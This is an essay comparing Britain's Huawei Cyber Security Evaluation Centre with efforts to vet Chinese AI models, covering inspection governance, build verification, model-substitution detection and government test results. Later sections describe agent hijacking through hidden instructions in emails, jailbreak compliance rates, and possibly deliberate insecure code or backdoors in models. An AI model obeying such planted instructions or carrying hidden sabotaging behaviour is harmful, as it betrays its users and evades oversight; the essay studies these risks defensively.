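# Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre as a precedent for vetting foreign AI models

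## How Britain set up an inspection centre for Huawei, and who controlled it

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which officials called "the Cell", opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff inspected equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telecoms operators, looking for weaknesses that a spy or saboteur could use. Huawei owned and funded the centre. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supervised the work, and from 2016 it did so through its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

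Governments that do not trust Chinese companies' AI models can ban them or try to inspect them. Britain faced a similar choice with Huawei's equipment and tried inspection for a decade, through the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. The body overseeing the centre published seven annual reports between 2015 and 2021, and from 2018 it offered only "limited assurance". In 2020 ministers decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks.

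Source code is a program as its developers write it, in a form people can read. Developers build it into a binary, the machine-readable version that the equipment runs. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whatever its cause. A backdoor is a hidden means of access, or a hidden behaviour, that somebody added deliberately. AI models also run on ordinary software, but a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines.

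### From the BT contract to the Cell

In 2003 BT, which ran much of Britain's telecoms infrastructure, invited bids for a £10 billion upgrade of its network. It awarded Huawei a contract for routers and other transmission equipment in December 2005 and began installing the equipment in January 2007. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, but the company denied any direct link with the Chinese government or military. By 2008 British intelligence assessors were warning that China could use Huawei equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic, and that such an attack would be very hard to detect.

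The fullest public account of these years is *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who scrutinise Britain's intelligence agencies. BT told civil servants in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying it. Nine months before BT awarded Huawei the contract, a government security body advised telecoms companies not to use an untrusted supplier's equipment at all. The civil servants could have blocked the purchase under the Telecommunications Act 1984, but they feared the diplomatic and trade consequences and a compensation claim from BT for hundreds of millions of pounds. They told no minister about the security concerns until January 2006, a month after the award.

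At first BT ran its own checks on Huawei equipment, with GCHQ's help. Then Huawei won contracts with other operators. In February 2010 the government took its concerns to Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed a security centre. The centre was meant to extend BT's protections to those other operators, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, since it wanted to persuade other governments to trust it.

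GCHQ never claimed that the Cell was enough by itself. It also relied on its own technical work, on contract terms between Huawei and the operators, and on network designs that limited where Huawei equipment could be used and made it easier to monitor. GCHQ witnesses told the committee that the equipment contained over a million lines of code, too many for anyone to read and be sure of having found everything. The original plan was to sample new hardware and software and concentrate on updates, because GCHQ's specialists thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden there.

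### How an inspection ran

Each year the operators, the NCSC and HCSEC ranked Huawei's products by risk and drew up a programme of work, which one of the NCSC's technical directors then signed off. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), one purpose of this joint process was to stop any one operator's commercial deadlines from dominating the programme.

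HCSEC then asked Huawei for the hardware and the source code. Huawei had 12 weeks to deliver hardware and 30 days to deliver code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). In the early years this step barely worked, because Huawei's headquarters was reluctant to let all its code leave China. HCSEC needed the platform code to assess the products fully, but it did not download any until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened.

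The centre's staff tested equipment either in isolation, which they called a product evaluation, or as part of a particular operator's network, which they called a solution evaluation. Solution evaluations took more work, but the operator learned more from them about its own exposure. The staff also wrote software tools to search Huawei's code automatically, because there was far more of it than a few dozen people could read.

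The NCSC used the findings to judge the risk to the country, the affected operators used them to manage the risk in their own networks, and Huawei's headquarters used them to repair the product. From 2012 the rule was that all three received the findings at the same time. If a vulnerability was of national significance, however, HCSEC could withhold the full details from Huawei while the British side protected itself. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that HCSEC did this in 2019.

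HCSEC was always small, with 22 staff in January 2013, 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. It completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. The number fell to 24 in 2020, when the pandemic limited how many people could work in the secure building, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and HCSEC met that target in 2018 and 2019.

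The centre constantly struggled to recruit staff. Every employee had to obtain Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. New staff worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and gained eight new staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016). Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

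### The charge of self-policing

An inspector is independent to the extent that the inspected party cannot influence what the inspector examines, finds or reports. This depends on who owns and funds the inspecting body, who hires and rewards its staff, who chooses what they examine, and who sees the results first. An inspector can be independent in some of these respects but not others. Huawei owned and funded HCSEC throughout, and the argument in 2013 was about whether putting the other arrangements outside Huawei's control could make up for that.

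Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that Huawei funded the Cell and GCHQ ran it, and they were unhappy to learn that the staff were Huawei employees. They called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide the necessary assurance or be seen to provide it, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. If that proved impossible, they wanted, at the very least, more GCHQ oversight, a formal duty on GCHQ to audit the work, and a government role in choosing the staff. They also noted that using the Cell was voluntary and only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment did so.

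GCHQ had defended the arrangement in its evidence. The Cell's director was a former GCHQ deputy director with full power over budget and hiring, and GCHQ assured the committee that no Chinese national had a say in the technical staff's pay, bonuses or promotion. It also saw advantages in having the inspectors on Huawei's payroll. As insiders, they could search the company's internal defect database, and they could press its engineers to write better code in a way that outside contractors could not.

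The committee answered this well. It pointed out that better engineering does not protect a country against vulnerabilities created deliberately, and that GCHQ had compared Huawei employees with outside contractors, whereas the committee had proposed using GCHQ's own staff.

Ministers agreed to a review, and Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, completed it in December 2013. In the four-page published summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he conceded that having Huawei employ the centre's staff "appeared to create conflicts of interest" but judged it the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. Darroch also thought the taxpayer might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei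 and its British customers. He called HCSEC a model for government collaboration with the private sector. City A.M. reported in *Huawei’s technology to receive closer scrutiny from government* that Huawei was pleased with the result.

The argument from access has some force, because the long wait for platform code had shown how much the Cell depended on Huawei's cooperation. But the government might have been able to compel access. The committee had noted in passing that the 1984 Act allowed the government to require access to software source code. The Cabinet Office considered the Act's powers ill-suited to this kind of risk, and using them could have meant litigation and compensation. Darroch does not discuss this option in his summary. The government instead relied on Huawei's consent and, in return, accepted that the inspectors would remain Huawei's employees.

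Darroch's recommendations were close to the committee's fallback position. GCHQ, which previously could only veto candidates through vetting, would lead senior appointments and chair the selection panel. A new Oversight Board would set HCSEC's yearly objectives, commission an annual audit of its independence, and report to the National Security Adviser.

The Oversight Board first met in 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Most members came from government, and BT and Vodafone each had a seat. The board judged HCSEC's independence, competence and effectiveness, but only for products relevant to national security. It had no authority over what the operators bought. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement, according to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation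 Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

The choice of a senior manager, however, had to be unanimous, so GCHQ could lead the process but not impose a candidate. When HCSEC needed a new managing director, Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed it. Martin chaired the interviews, and the successful candidate, David Pollington of Microsoft, flew to Shenzhen in January 2015 for Huawei to ratify his appointment.

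### What the auditors found, and what they left out

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei every year. The British government paid for the audit, but the chair and the deputy chair, a Huawei executive, both had to agree on the choice of auditor. The auditors examined budgets, personnel, procurement, planning, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. Each year the Oversight Board reported that they had found no major concerns.

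The auditors checked only whether HCSEC's controls operated as designed. By agreement with the Oversight Board, they gave no opinion on whether the governance model was appropriate, and they did not assess the quality of the technical work or the skill of the people doing it. The committee's complaint in 2013 had been about the design, and no audit ever addressed it.

Within those limits the audits were useful, because they found specific lapses. In the first one, Ernst & Young found that senior managers at Huawei UK had been calculating the bonuses of HCSEC staff, and that HCSEC's own managers learned the figures only after Huawei had issued them. This is hard to reconcile with what GCHQ had told the committee. The company under inspection was setting part of its inspectors' pay, even if no Chinese national took part in the calculation. The remedy was mild, requiring only that HCSEC's managers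 review the final amounts in future. The auditors also found four people working without full clearance, which the HCSEC Oversight Board attributed to a backlog in the government's own vetting.

Huawei's late delivery of hardware and software was the most persistent problem. In 2019 it missed the deadline for 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests, and one late software delivery delayed a scheduled review. In 2020 it was late with 6 of 9 hardware requests. The HCSEC Oversight Board listed the finding as unresolved from earlier years, but said that HCSEC's effectiveness had not suffered in 2020. A supplier could obstruct an inspection by delivering slowly, though nothing in the audits suggests that Huawei was trying to.

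In 2019 three reports reached Huawei before HCSEC had formally sent them to the NCSC or the operators. HCSEC had rated all the issues in them as low impact, and it changed its software so that Huawei could no longer receive a report first. The lapse seems minor compared with HCSEC's decision that year to withhold the details of a serious vulnerability from Huawei, its parent company. That decision is probably the best evidence that British officials, not Huawei, controlled who received results when a finding was serious.

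HCSEC's managing director could run its finances, hiring and procurement because Huawei had delegated those powers to him in a signed letter. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. The gap did no visible harm, but it showed that HCSEC's operational independence depended on Huawei continuing to renew the letter. In November 2020 HCSEC passed to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, so that it could keep working despite US sanctions, but Huawei remained the ultimate parent.

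The most serious lapse was a limit on the NCSC's freedom to decide which products HCSEC analysed. The HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that "a contractual matter" had in practice restricted this choice in 2020, and linked the matter to uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill. It did not describe the contract or name the products. It said the NCSC's discretion must be free of legal and practical constraints, and that Huawei understood this position. An inspector that cannot choose what to examine can miss important problems even if its work is competent and honest. Ernst & Young's four observations about HCSEC's independence that year did not mention the restriction.

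## Whether the code inspected was the code in use

HCSEC inspected source code, but the operators' equipment ran binaries, which could have been built from different code. The NCSC therefore wanted binary equivalence, a demonstration that the source code held in Banbury builds into a program equivalent to the one in the network. Without it, the inspectors could find real flaws in the code they had, but they could not give assurance about the equipment in the network.

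The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2019 that the two binaries had to be equivalent but not necessarily identical. Two builds of the same code can differ in trivial ways, for example because the build tools write the date into the program. The NCSC would accept such differences if Huawei could easily explain them.

### What makes a build repeatable

Developers build a program by compiling its source code into machine instructions and combining the result with ready-made components. The build is repeatable if the same code, tools and settings produce the same binary every time. This is only possible if developers record exactly which version of every file, tool and component they used. Engineers call this configuration management, and GCHQ first demanded it from Huawei in 2010.

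In 2018 HCSEC investigated why Huawei's builds were not repeatable, and found poor record-keeping almost everywhere. Builds started on machines that still held irrelevant source code and leftovers from earlier builds. Many tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same code. Components with the same version number contained significantly different code. Some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of these build environments in Banbury, and the NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what was in any given build.

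### The attempts from 2011 to 2020

HCSEC first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence in 2011, but it could not build the whole product from the code it had. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. This implies that for several years the inspectors had not seen all the code behind the equipment they were assessing.

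HCSEC described many of the build problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei rejected the findings. But that December, Huawei promised to supply full code and build environments and to deliver binary equivalence for all its products. It sent HCSEC the code again in 2017, finishing three months before the deadline, and every new package contained more code than before.

Even Huawei's own developers, who had the full code, could not repeat their builds. At the request of the NCSC and HCSEC, they analysed four products from different parts of the company and found the same failure in each. After a large joint effort, one of the four, which connects broadband lines to the operator's network, could be built repeatably into the version that Huawei distributed. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board expected the other three to follow within months and the rest of the range by mid-2020. The board said it could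 offer only limited assurance until then, because nobody could trace the inspected code through to the programs in use.

A year later the programme had missed this timetable. British operators could not deploy the one repeatable version because their networks could not meet its technical dependencies. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but HCSEC had not finished validating them. The Oversight Board now thought it "unclear whether there is any utility" in continuing the programme. HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that re-engineering Huawei's build process from scratch would be better.

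The results improved in 2019, when HCSEC verified eight product builds, which finally gave some confidence that it had inspected the versions of those products in British networks. Eight was still a small number, given that HCSEC completed 42 product evaluations that year. The NCSC had wanted equivalence to be a routine result of Huawei's normal development, but found that it remained "a bespoke project" and doubted that Huawei would sustain it.

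Eight builds also met the test in 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not name them, so they may have been the same eight. Huawei had promised equivalence from December 2020 for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain. The board's published reports cover nothing after that month, so they do not show whether Huawei kept the promise.

### One product, several versions

Verifying one build of a product did not verify the builds that other operators used. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station. The NCSC had expected a single version, which HCSEC would need to evaluate only once. Huawei said that all five came from one global product line, but its patches were so large that HCSEC had to analyse a different body of code for each operator. Huawei also gave the NCSC no evidence that other countries used the same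 versions, so HCSEC could not benefit from anyone else's analysis.

This made repairs harder to track, since a fix in one build might be missing from another. Operators also did not always wait for a version that HCSEC could evaluate. One deployed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, intending to upgrade to a version that HCSEC could assess, but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report.

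Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board cautioned in 2019 that linking source code to a binary gives no assurance about the quality of the engineering or its security. A badly written program can still compile to the same binary every time, and HCSEC continued to find serious defects in Huawei's code. A match is useful because the inspectors' findings, good or bad, then also apply to the equipment in use.

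### Checking which AI model is running

For an open-weight model, this check is much easier than it was for Huawei's equipment. Inspectors can test the same file that users run, with no build process in between, and they can identify the file with a cryptographic hash. A hash function computes a short string of characters from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A government laboratory could publish the hash of a Chinese model it had tested, and a hospital could compare it with the hash of its own copy.

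*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that auditors of conventional software already tie their findings to hashes. It also shows why a hash of the weights is not enough for an AI system. The system's behaviour also depends on the operator's standing instructions to the model, any filters and document searches around it, and the software that runs it. Two organisations with identical weights could therefore run systems that behave differently.

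Modified copies are another difficulty. Users often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or train it further on their own data. Every altered copy has a new hash, which does not show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. HCSEC had five versions of a base station to analyse, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make another version.

Customers who use a model on somebody else's computers cannot check its hash, because they never hold the file. The provider can change the model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

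Ristea and Mavroudis measured how often such changes might occur. Between March and May 2026 they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, and recorded the identifier OpenAI attached to each answer to mark the configuration behind it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers, and even the dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed, returned dozens. OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier covers, so the weights may not have changed, but an outside auditor had no way to tell whether they had.

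Resellers are a more obvious risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial services that sold access to models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the answers did not match the statistical fingerprint of the advertised model. One Google model scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The paper treats a fingerprint mismatch as evidence of substitution, not proof.

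Openly advertised hosts of open-weight models can be unreliable too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

### Testing a model from outside

Auditors who hold the weights can run their own copy and compare its answers with the service's. But an exact comparison usually fails even when the models are identical, because of a problem like Huawei's inconsistent build tools. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which varies with the hardware and the number of other users. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a Chinese model, given the same input 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

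Karvonen and colleagues test whether a service is running the expected model by checking its answers against a trusted copy. A language model scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor uses the same random seed as the service, the noise is identical. The auditor runs the service's answer through the trusted copy and measures how far each token scores below the one the copy would have chosen. When the service is running the same model, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The researchers needed only 300 tokens to detect heavily compressed weights almost without error.

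When a service returns only text and does not share its random seed, auditors must rely on weaker statistical tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text classifiers could not tell a compressed model from the original. Another test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

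Newer methods are better at detecting partial substitution. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this difference to detect low rates of substitution with few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests a service sends to a different model, and covers Chinese model families including DeepSeek, GLM and MiMo.

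These tests need a trustworthy reference for comparison, and the developer of a closed model controls the only one. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a developer who knows an auditor's questions could tune an updated model to answer them as the old one did, so the questions would not reveal the update.

The main alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a busy service's output by less than 3%. But the provider has to agree to use it, and the customer has to trust the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. This matters for a model running in China because the Chinese state is the adversary other governments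 have in mind.

### Tracing the weights to their origin

Binary equivalence linked the program in the network to code that people could read. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to link its weights to the data and software that produced them. Outsiders can rarely do this, because developers seldom release their full training data and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Rounding differences also make it unlikely that a repeated run would produce exactly the same weights. A government that downloads a model can prove that it has the same file as everyone else without knowing how the developer made the model.

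Repeating only part of the training would be cheaper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes in which a developer declares a training run and a verifier repeats portions of it on computers both sides trust. Such computers would be hard to arrange between rival states, and a developer might design data and code to fool the check. The paper lists detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems, and says many of the necessary technologies do not yet exist or lack serious testing. The schemes also assume that states have agreed to verification. A government assessing a Chinese model from outside has no such agreement, whereas HCSEC had Huawei's consent and still waited years for the full code.

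Even a complete repeat of the training would not let inspectors read a model the way HCSEC could read source code. Huawei's code was too long for anyone to read in full, but an engineer could work out what a given line did, and HCSEC could point to the exact place where a programmer had used an unsafe function. A model's weights are billions of numbers that mean little individually, and no readable original exists. Inspectors could use the training data to see what the model learned from, but not to deduce everything it will do.

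Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but they cannot yet fully explain how a large model produces its answers. For now, inspectors would have to judge a model mainly by testing its behaviour. If another copy of the weights had the same hash, they would know that their results applied to it, but not how the model would behave in situations they had not tested.

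## Careless defects, deliberate backdoors and "limited assurance"

A government that inspects foreign equipment may want to know whether it is badly made, whether somebody has sabotaged it, and whether its users can manage the risks in either case. Each question needs different evidence. Testing the equipment and reading its code can reveal bad engineering. Sabotage requires intent, which may not be evident from the code because a programmer can make a deliberate flaw look like a mistake. Whether users can manage the risks depends on the network around the equipment and on the supplier's ability to make repairs.

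The cause of a flaw also affects what inspectors should do about it. A careless supplier can fix a flaw once it is told, but a supplier working for a hostile state would also learn which of its deliberate flaws the inspectors can detect. HCSEC normally sent its findings to Huawei for repair. That makes sense for careless defects, and almost everything the Oversight Board published about Huawei's products concerned bad engineering.

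### Two versions of a base station

In June 2018 the Oversight Board asked HCSEC to compare two major versions of the software in Huawei's LTE eNodeB, the 4G base station that connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei had planned to have its engineering improvements in place by the time it finished the later version. The NCSC hoped for broad and consistent improvement, though it did not expect flawless software.

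Part of the comparison concerned OpenSSL, a free encryption library that often handles data from untrusted sources. Developers should keep it up to date, which is much easier with a single copy. The earlier version of the base station software contained 70 full copies, drawn from four OpenSSL releases, and 304 partial ones. The later version contained 6 full copies and 17 partial ones. This was real progress, but the code still contained fragments of ten releases. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the later version also appeared to be vulnerable to 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

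HCSEC also checked how the software handled memory. Programs constantly copy data from one place in memory to another. If the data is too long for the space set aside, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of the machine. A safe copying function is given the size of the destination and stays within it, a check that unsafe functions lack.

Huawei had required its developers to follow a secure coding standard since 2013. HCSEC counted the calls to safe and unsafe functions in the software of one circuit board that handled communication with untrusted parties. Unsafe functions accounted for about 11% of the calls that copied blocks of memory (over 600, against more than 5,000 safe ones), about 22% of those that copied text and about 9% of those that assembled formatted text.

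Some calls looked safe but were not. Huawei's programmers had defined some names as shorthand for other code, which the build tools substituted wherever the names appeared. Some of these names contained the word "safe" but stood for unsafe functions. The calls still listed the size of the destination, but the substitution discarded it. Other names did stand for safe functions, but the shorthand gave the length of the incoming data as the size of the destination. The function then compared that length with itself, so the check always passed.

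The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". That would be deliberate concealment, but not necessarily sabotage. A developer could have done it just to get old code through the company's checks without rewriting it.

In 2018, HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, many of them serious, to British operators. These included default passwords, weak encryption and flaws that could let an outsider crash the equipment. The number rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to HCSEC's growing skill and to some especially poor components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse.

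### An old operating system and a faulty repair

Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran another company's operating system, which was due to go out of mainstream support in 2020. Huawei intended to support many of the products for longer. The system also had an old design in which all programs shared one memory space, so a flaw in any of them could compromise the rest. Huawei bought extended support from the supplier, but this did not change the design.

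The NCSC had found the problem during a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, but repairs in the networks began only 18 months later. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, during the pandemic, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported life. The Oversight Board expected further work in 2021 to make the risk from the remaining 25% manageable.

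In 2019 HCSEC found a more urgent problem in Huawei's fixed-line access equipment. Badly written code that handled messages from users contained critical vulnerabilities, and the old operating system made them worse. Operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

Huawei patched the vulnerabilities on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. Although such a command would have been useful to a saboteur, the NCSC blamed Huawei's poor repair process, and the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote of "a complete lack of security awareness". The board did not publish its evidence for preferring that explanation. The NCSC had also demanded a full rewrite of the faulty code, and by the 2020 report Huawei had replaced much but not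 all of it. A year later the board reported that Huawei had fixed all the original vulnerabilities.

### What "limited assurance" meant

In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its level of assurance, saying it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the national security risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks. The reasons included the lack of binary equivalence and the newly discovered operating system problem. The board also called HCSEC's expertise "world-class". Britain's approach had assumed a supplier that followed good industry practice, which Huawei did not.

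The verdict of "limited assurance" concerned whether HCSEC could go on providing the information Britain needed to manage the risks in the long term. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2019 that it was not commenting on the current security of British networks, which also depended on how operators designed and ran them. Even limited assurance was possible only because HCSEC had learned a lot about the defects in the installed equipment. In an emergency, the NCSC could use that knowledge to tell Huawei how to repair the equipment. New products would be harder to manage, because Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another that findings about one product might not apply to another.

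This explanation makes the verdict more coherent, but "limited assurance" remained vague because the board did not say how much worse Huawei's engineering would have to be for the board to give no assurance at all.

The 2019 report found "no material progress" on the problems raised the year before, and the 2020 report found limited progress. Both repeated the verdict of limited assurance. The 2021 report found sustained progress on individual faults but "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering. It did not use the phrase "limited assurance", but it did not announce a higher level of assurance either. It said the NCSC expected to give "improved technical assurance" in future if a new telecoms security law worked as intended, so the improvement depended on legislation as well as on Huawei.

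### Huawei's $2 billion promise

In September 2018 the Oversight Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair a single product, and the parties settled on the 4G base station. Huawei's reply mostly described its existing processes and what they were supposed to achieve. The NCSC and the operators gave Huawei another four weeks but saw no substantive progress. The NCSC then wrote to the company demanding a credible plan both for the equipment already in Britain and for its wider engineering.

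Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It pointed out that Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement. The board wanted to see better engineering across several versions of several products, rather than in a single good build.

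A year later the NCSC had still seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable breakdown of the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones, and HCSEC had found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the programme. But the programme was only in its second year, and the board was not responsible for formally overseeing it. The 2021 report mentions the programme as a subject of earlier discussions but does not assess its progress, so the board's published reports do not show whether the spending eventually worked.

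### Why the defects do not rule out sabotage

In both 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe the defects HCSEC had identified resulted from Chinese state interference. It blamed poor engineering and poor basic security practice, and said a range of attackers could exploit the defects. The pattern of defects supports this, since they were widespread, broke Huawei's own rules, and were as useful to China's rivals as to China. A spy agency would probably prefer a backdoor that other agencies were unlikely to find.

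But the NCSC was talking only about the defects HCSEC had identified. It could not give the same opinion about flaws nobody had found, or about equipment that HCSEC had never matched to the code it held. A later update could also have added a backdoor to a product that had none when HCSEC examined it.

Careless engineering also makes sabotage easier to hide. An unsafe call added on purpose would look much like the hundreds of others. The NCSC wanted Huawei to be able to trace each program back to the people who wrote its code, but the company's records were too poor. An attacker might not need to plant a flaw, since knowing about an accidental one before the operators did could be enough.

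The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, draws a similar conclusion from the first four annual reports. It credits HCSEC with making Huawei's products more secure, but finds it "very difficult indeed" to establish by inspection that a product will not be used for spying. HCSEC could have found a crude backdoor, so the lack of any public report of one is weak evidence that the equipment it examined had none, but it does not show that Huawei's equipment was free of sabotage.

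### What governments have tested in Chinese AI models

The main public tests of Chinese AI models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI published its first results in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests.

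Some of the tests looked for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit, much as HCSEC did. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads while doing a job. Systems built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked systems sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. Other tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

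These large differences do not show that DeepSeek weakened its models on purpose, because less effort on security would produce the same results. CAISI also had an interest in the outcome, though a different one from HCSEC's. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

Later results make a general Chinese plot to ship vulnerable models look less likely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers and placed hijacking attempts in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each situation. None succeeded. When the testers used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models tested,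 but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with jailbreaks, but never refused in 10 longer tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. The results applied only to the downloaded weights, because CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service. They were also soon out of date, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month, according to NIST.

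Much of the other government testing measured what the models could do. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models when CAISI tested it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Such tests help a government judge what criminals might do with a model, but a hospital can learn very little from them about whether the model could harm the hospital itself.

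The tests did find one kind of behaviour that is probably deliberate. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored when used in Chinese. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so some of this is compliance with the law. This state influence is open, and testers can find it by asking about the affected subjects.

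The remit of the American centre, now called CAISSI, covers "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes no test for backdoors, and the published summaries of the DeepSeek and Kimi K3 evaluations mention none. As with HCSEC, most of the public evidence concerns quality rather than sabotage.

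### When intent cannot be read from the result

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a finding that is much harder to classify. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied the background details in the request. About 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities when the request contained no politically sensitive details. The figure was about 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on how to write the program safely.

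CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write weaker code for the Chinese government's opponents, though a saboteur might want such a model. CrowdStrike suggested instead that training the model to follow the party line might have given it negative associations with certain subjects, which affected unrelated work. Both explanations predict the same insecure programs, so counting more of them would not show which is right.

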